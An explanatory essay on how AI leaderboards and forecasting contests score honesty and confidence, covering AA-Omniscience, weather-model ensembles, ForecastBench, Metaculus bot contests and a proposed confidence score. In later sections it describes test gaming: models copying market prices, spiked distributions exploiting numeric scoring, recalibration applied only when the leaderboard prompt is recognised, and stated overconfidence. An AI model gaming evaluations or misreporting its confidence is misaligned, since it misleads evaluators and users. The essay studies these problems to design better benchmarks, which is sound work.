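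In August 2026, the firm also replaced the model that grades AA-Omniscience with a newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the effect of this and two similar replacements as small, with most models moving by less than a point on the Index. But the hallucination rate made up only 4% of the Index at the time, so a 12-point change in that rate would have moved the Index by only about half a point. The Decoder gave Opus 5's hallucination rate as 50%, whereas the score of 37 and accuracy of 61% that Artificial Analysis listed in August imply a rate of about 62%. The new grader could account for the difference, or the two figures could describe different settings.

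The leaderboard may have influenced some developers, particularly Google and Z AI, whose models changed sharply within a few months of its launch. But the timing is the only evidence, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic moved in the other direction, so any influence was neither uniform nor strong enough to outweigh other goals. A better test would give GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 the same questions without mentioning abstaining, with the same settings and grader. If GLM-5 then guessed as often as GLM-4.7, its higher score would mostly reflect how it responds to the instruction about abstaining.

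## AI systems already ranked by proper scores

On AA-Omniscience, a model can indicate its confidence only by answering or abstaining. AI weather models and AI systems that forecast world events output explicit probabilities, and organizers rank them with scores related to the Brier and logarithmic scores.

### Squared error and blurred weather maps

Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model it released in 2023, to produce a single forecast that minimizes squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. That average is often sensible for a single temperature, but the average of several possible weather maps can show weather that never happens.

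Suppose a storm is certain to drop 50 mm of rain on one of ten towns, each equally likely, and leave the other nine dry. A realistic map puts the whole storm over one town. It has a 90% chance of showing the storm over the wrong town, which produces two large errors, one where it predicted the storm and one where the storm hit. A map with 5 mm of rain in every town has half the expected squared error, the lowest of any single map.

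More outcomes are possible further ahead, so a model trained this way tends to smooth its longer-range maps more. Ranking models by squared error also favors smooth maps, regardless of the training method.

Meteorologists usually handle this uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one way the weather could develop. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, can score an ensemble at each place. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or less, and y is the outcome, then

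CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome was x or less and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "Will there be x millimeters of rain or less?", added up over every possible x. The Brier score is proper for each of those questions, so the total is proper too. Lower is better. The same score can also be written as

CRPS = (average distance from the members to the outcome) − ½ (average distance between two members).

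The second term gives credit for spread. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is just its absolute error. These are the expected totals for the ten towns:

| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| One map, with the storm over one town | 4,500 | 90 |
| One map, with 5 mm everywhere | 2,250 | 90 |
| One map, dry everywhere | 2,500 | 50 |
| Ten maps, each with the storm over a different town | 2,250 (for their average) | 45 |

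The average of the ten realistic maps has the same squared error as the drizzle map. Under the CRPS, the ensemble of ten maps scores best, though the dry map comes close because nine of the towns stay dry.

The CRPS scores each town separately, so a good score doesn't guarantee realistic maps. If some of the ten maps had storms over three towns and others had none, the score would still be 45 as long as each town was wet in exactly one map.

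### Training on a proper score

*AIFS-CRPS*, from December 2024, describes a model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained on a version of this score that reduces a slight bias against small ensembles. The ordinary formula averages the distance over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. An ensemble of eight random draws therefore gets only seven eighths of the credit it should get for spread, which encourages too narrow a spread.

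A "fair" version leaves out the self-pairs, but if all the members except one match the outcome exactly, the last one can be any distance away without changing the score. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) introduces an "almost fair" version that removes most of the bias and avoids this flaw.

In medium-range forecasts, roughly the first two weeks, the trained model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times. It also did better several weeks ahead, but there the two were about level after correction for each model's typical bias.

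The result can't be attributed to the score alone, because the two systems differ in almost everything else. A cleaner test would train the same network once on squared error and once on the CRPS. Developers can also get a realistic spread without training on the CRPS. GenCast, Google DeepMind's 2024 successor to GraphCast, produces an ensemble of sharp forecasts with a diffusion model, the kind of system that many image generators use.

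None of these results measures the effect of a leaderboard, which puts less direct pressure on a model than its training objective does.

### ECMWF's AI Weather Quest

Weather models now compete on public rankings. WeatherBench 2, Google's comparison of weather models, reports squared error for single forecasts and the CRPS for ensembles. ECMWF runs a live contest, the AI Weather Quest, in which teams forecast temperature, pressure and rainfall for periods starting 19 and 26 days ahead. *The AI Weather Quest* describes leaderboards that ECMWF updates every Friday.

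The contest uses the ranked probability score, which works like the CRPS but with a few ordered categories. It penalizes a team less for putting probability in a category next to the correct one than in a distant one, and it is proper, unlike the credit for near misses in the early influenza contest. ECMWF turns it into a skill score by comparing it with the score for climatology, the long-run frequencies for the place and season.

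That division could bring back the misreporting incentive that Murphy found in daily skill scores. With three equally likely categories (cool, normal and warm), climatology scores 0.56 if the weather turns out cool or warm but only 0.22 if it turns out normal. If each place and week had its own ratio, the same error would count 2.5 times as much in normal weather, so teams would gain by shifting their forecasts towards normal. The seasonal score greatly weakens this incentive because, according to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, it pools the scores from every place and week before comparing them with climatology.

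MicroEnsemble, a team with members from Microsoft, Harvard and other institutions, won the first autumn season. According to its own *AI Weather Quest* page, it placed first for every variable at both lead times, ahead of the operational models of six forecasting agencies. One of the team's later methods, MicroDuet, corrects ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and has twice the skill of ECMWF's own bias-corrected version.

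ECMWF's *Newsletter #188* reports that more teams beat climatology over the contest's first year. Several of the good methods corrected existing forecasts or combined several models. A proper score rewards these methods because they make the probabilities more accurate, whatever objective the developers used to train the original models. The contest may have encouraged the improvement, but some seasons are easier to predict than others, and the contest had no comparison group of teams working without a leaderboard.

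### ForecastBench and its difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks AI systems that forecast world events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes its rounds of 500 yes-or-no questions, issued every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which an automated system generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. One dataset question asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later.

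The baseline leaderboard tests models without tools or other help. The tournament leaderboard is open to outside developers, who can give models web search, train them further or combine several of them. The two kinds of question count equally toward the overall score.

New models answer new questions, so comparing their plain Brier scores would reward a model for entering during an easy fortnight. ForecastBench therefore estimates how difficult each question was. For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose two events both happen:

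| Market price | Model's forecast | Market's Brier score (difficulty) | Model's Brier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.11 |

The model's Brier score is worse on the second event than on the first, but its adjusted score is better because it beat the market there. Its average difference is −0.04. ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, about 0.077 in August 2026, to get an adjusted Brier score of 0.037.

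Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the entrants' scores. Suppose model A scores 0.10 on one set of questions and model C scores 0.22 on another. Model B answers both sets and scores 0.15 on the first and 0.25 on the second. B's results suggest that the second set is harder by 0.10, so C's 0.22 is equivalent to about 0.12 on the first set, slightly worse than A's 0.10. The real calculation fits all the entrants and questions at once, and assumes that a hard question worsens every entrant's score by the same amount.

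The adjustment for market questions keeps the score proper, since an entrant's report doesn't affect the market price it is compared with. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that adjusting for difficulty doesn't change whether a score is proper. An entrant could in principle trade in a small market to make its price less accurate and the question look harder. But everyone in that round would get the same benefit, so the entrant would gain an advantage only over systems scored in other rounds.

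For dataset questions, an entrant's own scores affect the estimated difficulty. If everyone answers the same questions, this overlap only shrinks the effect of the entrant's own Brier score by a constant proportion, so honesty is still the best strategy. When entrants answer different questions, the effect is more complicated, but with hundreds of entrants, each one has little influence on the estimate.

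The market adjustment makes entrants look better on uncertain questions because it subtracts the market's whole score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, found that when the market's Brier score on a question is worse by 0.1, the average entrant's is worse by only about 0.067. An entrant free to choose its questions could answer only the uncertain ones, but ForecastBench requires forecasts on 95% of the questions and fills in a forecast of 50% for any that are missing.

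### An improper index with the same ranking

In March 2026, ForecastBench began to publish its results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score).

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50, and one with perfect foresight gets 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, first called the index strictly proper, then corrected the claim after readers objected. With one question, the square root undoes the squaring and leaves the absolute error, so a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. The problem shrinks quickly as questions are added. With ten independent events that the forecaster thinks are each 70% likely, the best forecast to report for each is about 72%. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions.

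The ranking doesn't change if the organizers average the Brier scores first and then take the square root, because a lower average always gives a higher index. Taking the square root of each question's score before averaging would have ranked entrants by absolute error and rewarded false certainty.

The index is still hard to compare across dates. Superforecasters' forecasts from July 2024 had an average Brier score of 0.083 on the market questions that had resolved, compared with 0.100 for the market, a difference of −0.017. Those forecasts haven't changed, but Dominus found that their published market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. The average difficulty added back to every score had risen by 37% because newer questions were harder.

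### How AI systems compare with superforecasters

In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, which searches for evidence and combines several models, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On August 11, its market index was 76.6 and the superforecasters' was 75.6.

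The superforecasters' scores come from 39 people who forecast once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is extrapolated because the AI systems answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. On market questions, the comparison works only if market prices were about as accurate in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate, the AI systems were held to a higher standard than the superforecasters were, and the ranking understates the AI systems' skill. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

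### Metaculus scores entrants against one another

Metaculus avoids most of this extrapolation by having AI systems and people answer the same questions. Its FutureEval contests pay $50,000 a season to the developers of forecasting bots. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast on 297 yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric questions in spring 2026. Ten of the site's best human forecasters, its Pros, answered 99 of those questions.

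The bots are ranked by the site's peer score, which is 100 times the difference between an entrant's logarithmic score and the average of the others'. If three bots give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens, their peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55, which add up to zero. A hard question lowers everybody's logarithmic score, so the differences remain comparable.

A bot's forecast doesn't change the other bots' scores, so it maximizes its expected peer score on each question by forecasting honestly. Metaculus ranks bots by their total peer score and counts a skipped question as zero, so a developer who expects a bot to do worse than average on a question has a reason to skip it, but not to submit a false forecast. The payment rule squares each total, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls it "essentially proper" when a contest has enough independent questions.

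Metaculus averages scores over time in its ordinary contests. When a question resolves early, Metaculus counts the remaining days as zeros instead of dropping them, which avoids the flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found on Good Judgment Open. The bots' contest doesn't need this correction, because Metaculus scores only the forecast each bot has in place when the question closes.

To compare bots with people, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the top ten bots and does the same for the Pros. It picks the bots using questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot that was lucky on the shared questions can't get onto the team that way. The team score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros'. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest figures:

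| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. In the summer, four individual Pros still finished ahead of every bot.

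The ranking among the bots is less certain. The top ten in spring had average peer scores between 13 and 19, with margins of error of about 4 points either way, so the contest couldn't clearly separate them.

Metaculus also tests the underlying models by running them with the same simple instructions on most of its open questions. It compares each pair of models on the questions they both answered and combines the differences into a skill score for each model, with GPT-4o set to zero. This pairwise comparison serves much the same purpose as ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment. Metaculus counts only forecasts from a model's first year, because performance tends to worsen as training data ages.

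Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup alongside people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the companies that entered.

### Good scores without forecasting skill

A proper score rewards entrants for reporting what they believe, regardless of where their beliefs came from. On ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, models received market prices with the questions, and several copied them. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

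Copying a market's price can be honest, since a model that has nothing to add to a good market's price should report that price. But its score is then weak evidence of its own ability to forecast.

The market prices in the questions were ten days old by the time forecasts were due. Dominus calculated that an entrant that submitted them unchanged would have had a market index of 70.9 in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models had a median of 51.5 without the prices, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with them. So the prices accounted for most of the models' apparent skill, and the models would still have scored higher by copying them exactly.

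Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price entrants were shown, but the adjusted scores use the later, more accurate price from the due date. The superforecasters were also shown the older price. They and Cassi's system came closest to showing a real advantage over the market.

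The baseline leaderboard withholds prices, so its results are better evidence of what a model can work out without them. But the Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard. Dominus recommends that the tournament leaderboard show the score an entrant would get by copying the prices, so that readers can see how much each entrant adds.

Metaculus makes copying harder by hiding the Pros' forecasts from the bots and giving the bots only 90 minutes to answer each question. In many of its other contests, it hides its users' combined forecast at first. These measures can't stop a bot from finding a similar question on another site.

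Some bots gained points from the way Metaculus scored numerical questions. When the answer must be a whole number, such as the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, the site still accepts a smooth probability curve over all values, and the logarithmic score depends on the curve's height at the outcome. If a bot squeezes the probability for each whole number into a spike a tenth as wide, the curve is ten times as high there, and the score rises by ln(10), or about 2.3.

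Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution". The spikes are an honest forecast, because the bot has good reason to think that fractions are impossible, but they show no special knowledge of aircraft deliveries. People couldn't easily draw them on the site's forecasting page, so the bots had an unfair advantage. When Metaculus finds such a question, it converts the question to a format that gives each whole number its own probability.

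Leaked outcomes are a more serious problem for tests that use past events. A model may have learned the result in training, or a search may turn up a page updated after the event. A model that finds the answer can honestly report 100% and get a perfect score. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tries to prevent this by posing questions as of a past date and allowing only information published before it. One question, dated July 1, 2026, is about a British economic growth figure published on August 13. The result is trustworthy only if the date filter works and the model's training data contains nothing about the outcome.

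ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests use only questions about events that haven't been decided yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this the ideal method, but it is slow. ForecastBench waits until 50 days after a model's first forecasts to add it to the main leaderboards, because earlier scores are too unreliable. GPT-5 submitted its first forecasts on August 31, 2025, so it wasn't due to appear until October 20. Many of its questions would still have been open then, since some are about events a year or more away.

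## How a leaderboard could score honesty and keep models comparable

Forecasting contests must wait for events, but a leaderboard of factual questions already has the answers and can score a stated confidence immediately. The operator could ask each model for its best answer and the probability, q, that the answer is right. Let g be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. From g and q, the operator can calculate the model's score under any penalty without asking the question again.

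### Averaging over every threshold

The calculation starts with the points for a single threshold t, using the rule from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026). A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns 0. The operator counts the model as answering if its confidence q is above t and as abstaining otherwise. A reply with 60% confidence therefore counts as an answer at every threshold below 0.6 and as an abstention at every threshold of 0.6 or above.

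Thresholds above q contribute nothing, so the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 only needs the part from 0 to q:

- if the answer is right, ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2
- if the answer is wrong, ∫₀^q (−t) dt = −q²/2

One formula covers both cases:

½ × [g − (g − q)²].

Doubling it gives g − (g − q)², which is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model on the same quantity. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived it by averaging over thresholds, as above, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. We call it the "confidence score" here.

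The score ranges from −1 for a wrong answer given with certainty to 1 for a right answer given with certainty. An answer given with 0% confidence scores 0 whether it is right or wrong, the same as abstaining. A model can raise its expected score by knowing more, but not by misreporting its confidence.

The Brier score alone would make a poor leaderboard. Wu and colleagues asked several models for answers and confidences on SimpleQA, and the last column below combines their figures:

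| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.178 | 0.260 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.327 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.436 | 0.109 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.214 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 29.9% | 0.284 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the confidence score | 5.8% | 0.341 | −0.283 |

A small model that gets 6% of the questions right has a better Brier score than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gets 55% right. The confidence score ranks Gemini higher. It also separates the two Claude settings, which are almost equally accurate.

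Calibration error has the same weakness as the Brier score. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every answer wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. Model A gives 90% confidence on every question. Model B gives 90% on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 15% on the other 40, of which it gets 6 right. The table shows their average points at three thresholds and their confidence scores, along with what A would get by honestly giving 60%.

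| Model | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stating 90% every time | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.270 |
| A, stating 60% every time | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.495 |

At a threshold of 0.1, both models answer everything and tie. At 0.5, B withholds the 40 answers in which it has low confidence, while A's confidence doesn't indicate which of its answers to withhold. At 0.75, A's overconfidence starts to lower its score, because it keeps answering when it should abstain. Honest calibration would raise A's score by 0.09. B gains a further 0.135 because its confidence distinguishes its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones.

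### One penalty, several penalties or a stated confidence

A single fixed penalty, like the one on AA-Omniscience, is the simplest alternative. The model answers or abstains as it would for a user, and nobody has to interpret a number. But the operator has to decide how heavily to penalize mistakes on behalf of everyone who reads the leaderboard, and that decision can determine which model ranks first.

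In September 2026, Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, showed how much it matters by rescoring published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. Four of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Rank by accuracy | Rank, penalty of 1 | Rank, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
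| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first at a penalty of 2 because it gave so few answers, even though fewer than a quarter of them were right. All eight models score below zero at both penalties, so the ranking mostly rewards answering fewer questions.

Ravikumar recommends publishing results for a range of penalties, so that readers can look up the ranking for the penalty that reflects how much errors matter to them. Any sensible set of points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions reduces to one threshold, so results across the full range of thresholds cover every such scheme. They also show when a model stops being worth consulting, because a model outscores abstaining on every question only while the share of its attempted answers that are right exceeds the threshold. For o1-preview,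 that share was 47%.

Rescoring old answers doesn't let a model become more careful as the penalty rises, though. The operator could state each penalty in the question, as an open rubric does, and rerun the test, but Moon found that small models' abstentions depended far more on the wording than on the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the RiskEval test in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* and found that the stated penalty also had little effect on larger models.

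The same models' stated confidences were more useful than their decisions about whether to answer. Wang and colleagues used each confidence to decide whether the model should have answered. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where always abstaining gives 0. All ten models improved but still scored below zero.

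This is a reason to ask each model for its confidence once and apply the thresholds afterwards. The operator can then use a single run to plot each model's points at every threshold, in a chart meteorologists call a Murphy diagram. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a forecast that does better at every threshold also does better under every proper score. If two models' curves cross, readers can compare them at the thresholds that suit their use, such as high ones for a hospital or low ones for collecting quiz ideas. Readers who want a single ranking can use the confidence score, which is twice the area under the curve.

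### How much overconfidence should cost

The confidence score penalizes overconfidence only lightly when a model is usually right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, answering questions as an agent, gave an average confidence of 98.5% on 123 answers and got 82.9% of them right. Its confidence score on those answers would be about 0.66, and stating 82.9% each time would have raised that to only 0.69. A model with 81.4% accuracy that stated its confidence honestly would also score about 0.66. Exaggerating by about 16 points therefore lowered the model's score only as much as a 1.5-point drop in accuracy would lower an honest model's.

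Doubling the Brier term would be a mistake, because a model with an honest confidence of p would then have an expected score of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. Below that level, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and score zero.

Giving more weight to high thresholds is safer. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score averaged over thresholds never rewards a deliberately wrong answer, whatever the weights. One version keeps Kalai and colleagues' original scale, in which a right answer always earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) at threshold t. Averaged over thresholds, a model with stated confidence q scores q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Under this rule, GPT-5.6-sol would score about 0.27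 instead of the 0.53 it could get by being honest.

But this score has no lower limit. A single wrong answer given with 100% confidence would put a model in last place permanently, even if the mistake was in the answer key, so the operator would have to cap stated confidence at, say, 99%. For a general leaderboard, the equal weighting is easier to defend, provided the operator also publishes the curve and the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

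### Keeping models comparable

Every model should answer every question. ForecastBench has to adjust scores for difficulty because its entrants forecast different events, but a leaderboard with a fixed set of questions can avoid that adjustment.

A leaderboard also has to count the questions that a model declines. Suppose a model says it is 95% confident on the easy half of a test and is right 95% of the time, but says 70% on the hard half and is right 30% of the time. If it answers everything, the average gap between confidence and success is 20 points. If it declines the hard half and the operator checks calibration only on attempted questions, the gap falls to zero, even though the model is no better calibrated on the hard half. In Ravikumar's table, the share of unanswered questions ranges from 0.9% to 75.3%, so calibration on attempted questions would cover almost the whole test for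 one model and about a quarter of it for another.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a private test of 200 multiple-choice questions, asked 15 models for an answer and a probability. It treated each refusal as a random choice among the four options with 25% confidence. This is sensible because dropping refusals would have helped the models that refused the hardest questions. On open questions, the equivalent is to count a refusal as 0% confidence, which scores zero.

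*ConfidenceBench*, however, ranks models by Brier score alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 with an accuracy of 82.7%, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105 with an accuracy of 70.5%. The two look practically equal by Brier score, but their confidence scores would be 0.72 and 0.60.

The operator should divide by the number of questions, never by a count that depends on the model's answers. The Artificial Analysis index uses such a count as the denominator of its hallucination rate, so an extra right answer can lower a model's place there.

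Every model also has to be asked for its confidence in the same words. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two similar wordings on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the confidences. This suggests that a model ranks its answers by confidence in much the same order under either wording, but one wording could still raise every confidence by ten points without changing the correlation. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that changing the instruction can shift measured calibration considerably, and recommends publishing the full prompt. If the operator supplies the prompt, developers of open models also don't need to build in a special way of abstaining, a requirement that Ravikumar thinks would favor the companies that sell access to their models.

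Leaderboards need error margins because small leads can come from luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. The entry in first place is usually there partly because the tasks happened to suit it, so its score tends to overstate its ability. To estimate this effect, they ranked all the entries again on 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks. The two leaders had tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. Each could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and 13 entries belonged in the same top tier.

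The record score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. When Xu and colleagues ranked entries on half the tasks in various benchmarks and checked the winners on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the winning score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

Their method works for any score with fixed limits, so an operator could rescale the confidence score to run from 0 to 1 and then apply the method. Adding questions would reduce the overstatement slowly. It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

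An operator who switched from accuracy to the new measures all at once could no longer compare new models with old ones. Ravikumar suggests first adding the new measures beside accuracy on existing benchmarks and showing where the rankings differ, then making the new measures the main ranking. The same replies can be used for both scores, since accuracy depends only on g. But asking for a confidence might change some answers, so the operator should also run the old prompt during the transition.

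### Whether the race for first place would still distort reports

A proper score doesn't guarantee honesty if developers care only about finishing first. But they gain little from misreporting when the leaderboard has thousands of questions with reliable answers.

Suppose that each of a model's answers independently has a 70% chance of being right, and that with honest reports its expected score is one standard deviation short of what it needs to win. Its chance of winning is then 15.9%. These are the results of exaggerating:

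| Number of questions | Chance if honest | Best report | Chance with the best report | Chance if it states 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.9% | 74.4% | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| 4,000 | 15.9% | 70.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |

The incentive to exaggerate never quite disappears, but with 4,000 questions the most advantageous exaggeration is under one percentage point and gains almost nothing. A large exaggeration is a bad mistake, because as the number of questions grows, the penalty for exaggerating grows steadily and luck matters less. This fits what Monroe and colleagues found about close rivals.

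So the operator doesn't need a lottery or a method like WOMAC that estimates the true probabilities from rivals' reports. But the calculation assumes that a model's mistakes are independent. If one misconception affects a model's answers across a whole subject, hundreds of them can be wrong together, and luck matters more.

Repeated entries are a bigger worry. A developer who submits twenty nearly identical versions and publicizes the best gets twenty chances at a lucky score without misreporting anything. Limiting the number of entries, or scoring the chosen version again on new questions, would address this better than any change to the scoring formula.

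### Recalibrating the numbers

A developer could also raise the score by correcting the stated confidences after the model produces them. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, a few lines of software can replace every 95% with 70%. The usual method, Platt scaling, uses questions with known answers to fit two numbers, a and b, then changes the log odds of each stated probability from x to ax + b.

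This method can work very well. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that the method reduced a small Llama model's calibration error on one set of questions from 0.568 to 0.008. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same method improved four models' Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102 without changing which cases each model rated as more likely.

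Even a cruder correction could change a leaderboard. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence had been set to 55% for every SimpleQA answer, its confidence score would have risen from 0.11 to 0.30, ahead of GPT-5. This would remove the penalty for overconfidence without making the model any better at distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones, and a user would learn nothing from seeing the same number every time.

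A corrected number is more useful than an inflated one, so recalibration isn't cheating in itself, but users may never see the corrected number. The software could recognize the leaderboard's standard prompt and correct the number only there, while the model's output in ordinary conversation still presented a doubtful date as certain.

A separate component can do more than correct the scale. Terven and colleagues trained an additional copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers, which they left unchanged. On a set of trivia questions, the chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one rose from 78% to 85%. Using the copy's judgments to decide which answers to show raised the share shown from 20% to 31% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23% to 15%. Users would benefit only if the developer included the component in the product.

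An operator has several ways to limit the problem:

- Test the product that customers use, with the same settings, and ask for the confidence in varied wordings that developers don't see beforehand.
- Include new subjects. When Terven and colleagues applied corrections fitted on trivia to questions from real web searches, even the better judge did worse than always abstaining.
- Publish a second score for recalibrated confidences. The operator would fit the correction for every model on half the questions and apply it to the other half, then do the reverse. A model that gains a lot has a problem with its scale, and hidden recalibration would give a developer no advantage in this column.
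- Ask some of the questions in the ordinary way, without requesting a number, and score the wording of the reply.

Only the last of these examines how the model talks to users. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a list of phrases, from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt", each rated for how much confidence it conveys. A grader could use such a list to convert "I think it was 1912" to, for example, 70% and then apply the confidence score. A language model produced the ratings, guided by examples meant to keep them close to human judgments, so they would need checking with real readers. Even a rough version would expose a model that reports 60% when asked for a number but otherwise states the same answer without hedging.

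### Training on the score

Developers would probably go beyond correcting the output and train models on the score itself. Damani and colleagues' results suggest this could be good for users, since the average gap between confidence and success fell sharply while accuracy stayed about the same. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

The exact formula matters a great deal. In July 2026, Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with different rewards. These are some of the resulting accuracies, on questions with missing background material and on difficult mathematics:

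| Reward | Missing material, easy | Missing material, hard | Mathematics, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Right answers minus Brier score | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier score | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Right answers minus logarithmic loss | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threshold average with no lower limit | 61% | 19% | 33% |

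With the Brier score alone, the model learned to get everything wrong and report that its answers were wrong. With the doubled Brier term, it gave up mainly on the harder questions, sometimes replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The theory predicts both failures, but not the result in the last row, where a reward that should be safe still lowered accuracy in mathematics by 20 points. That drop is another reason to prefer the plain confidence score, which did nearly as well as rewarding right answers only.

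Training may also carry over to other subjects. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the confidence score using only mathematics problems. Its Brier score on SimpleQA improved from 0.76 to 0.34, although it still knew very few of the answers. They had first tried stating a different threshold in each training question, but this had almost no effect on the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a newer method meant to fix this. All these experiments used small models, so they don't show how much the largest ones would gain.

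### Wrong answer keys, long answers and agents

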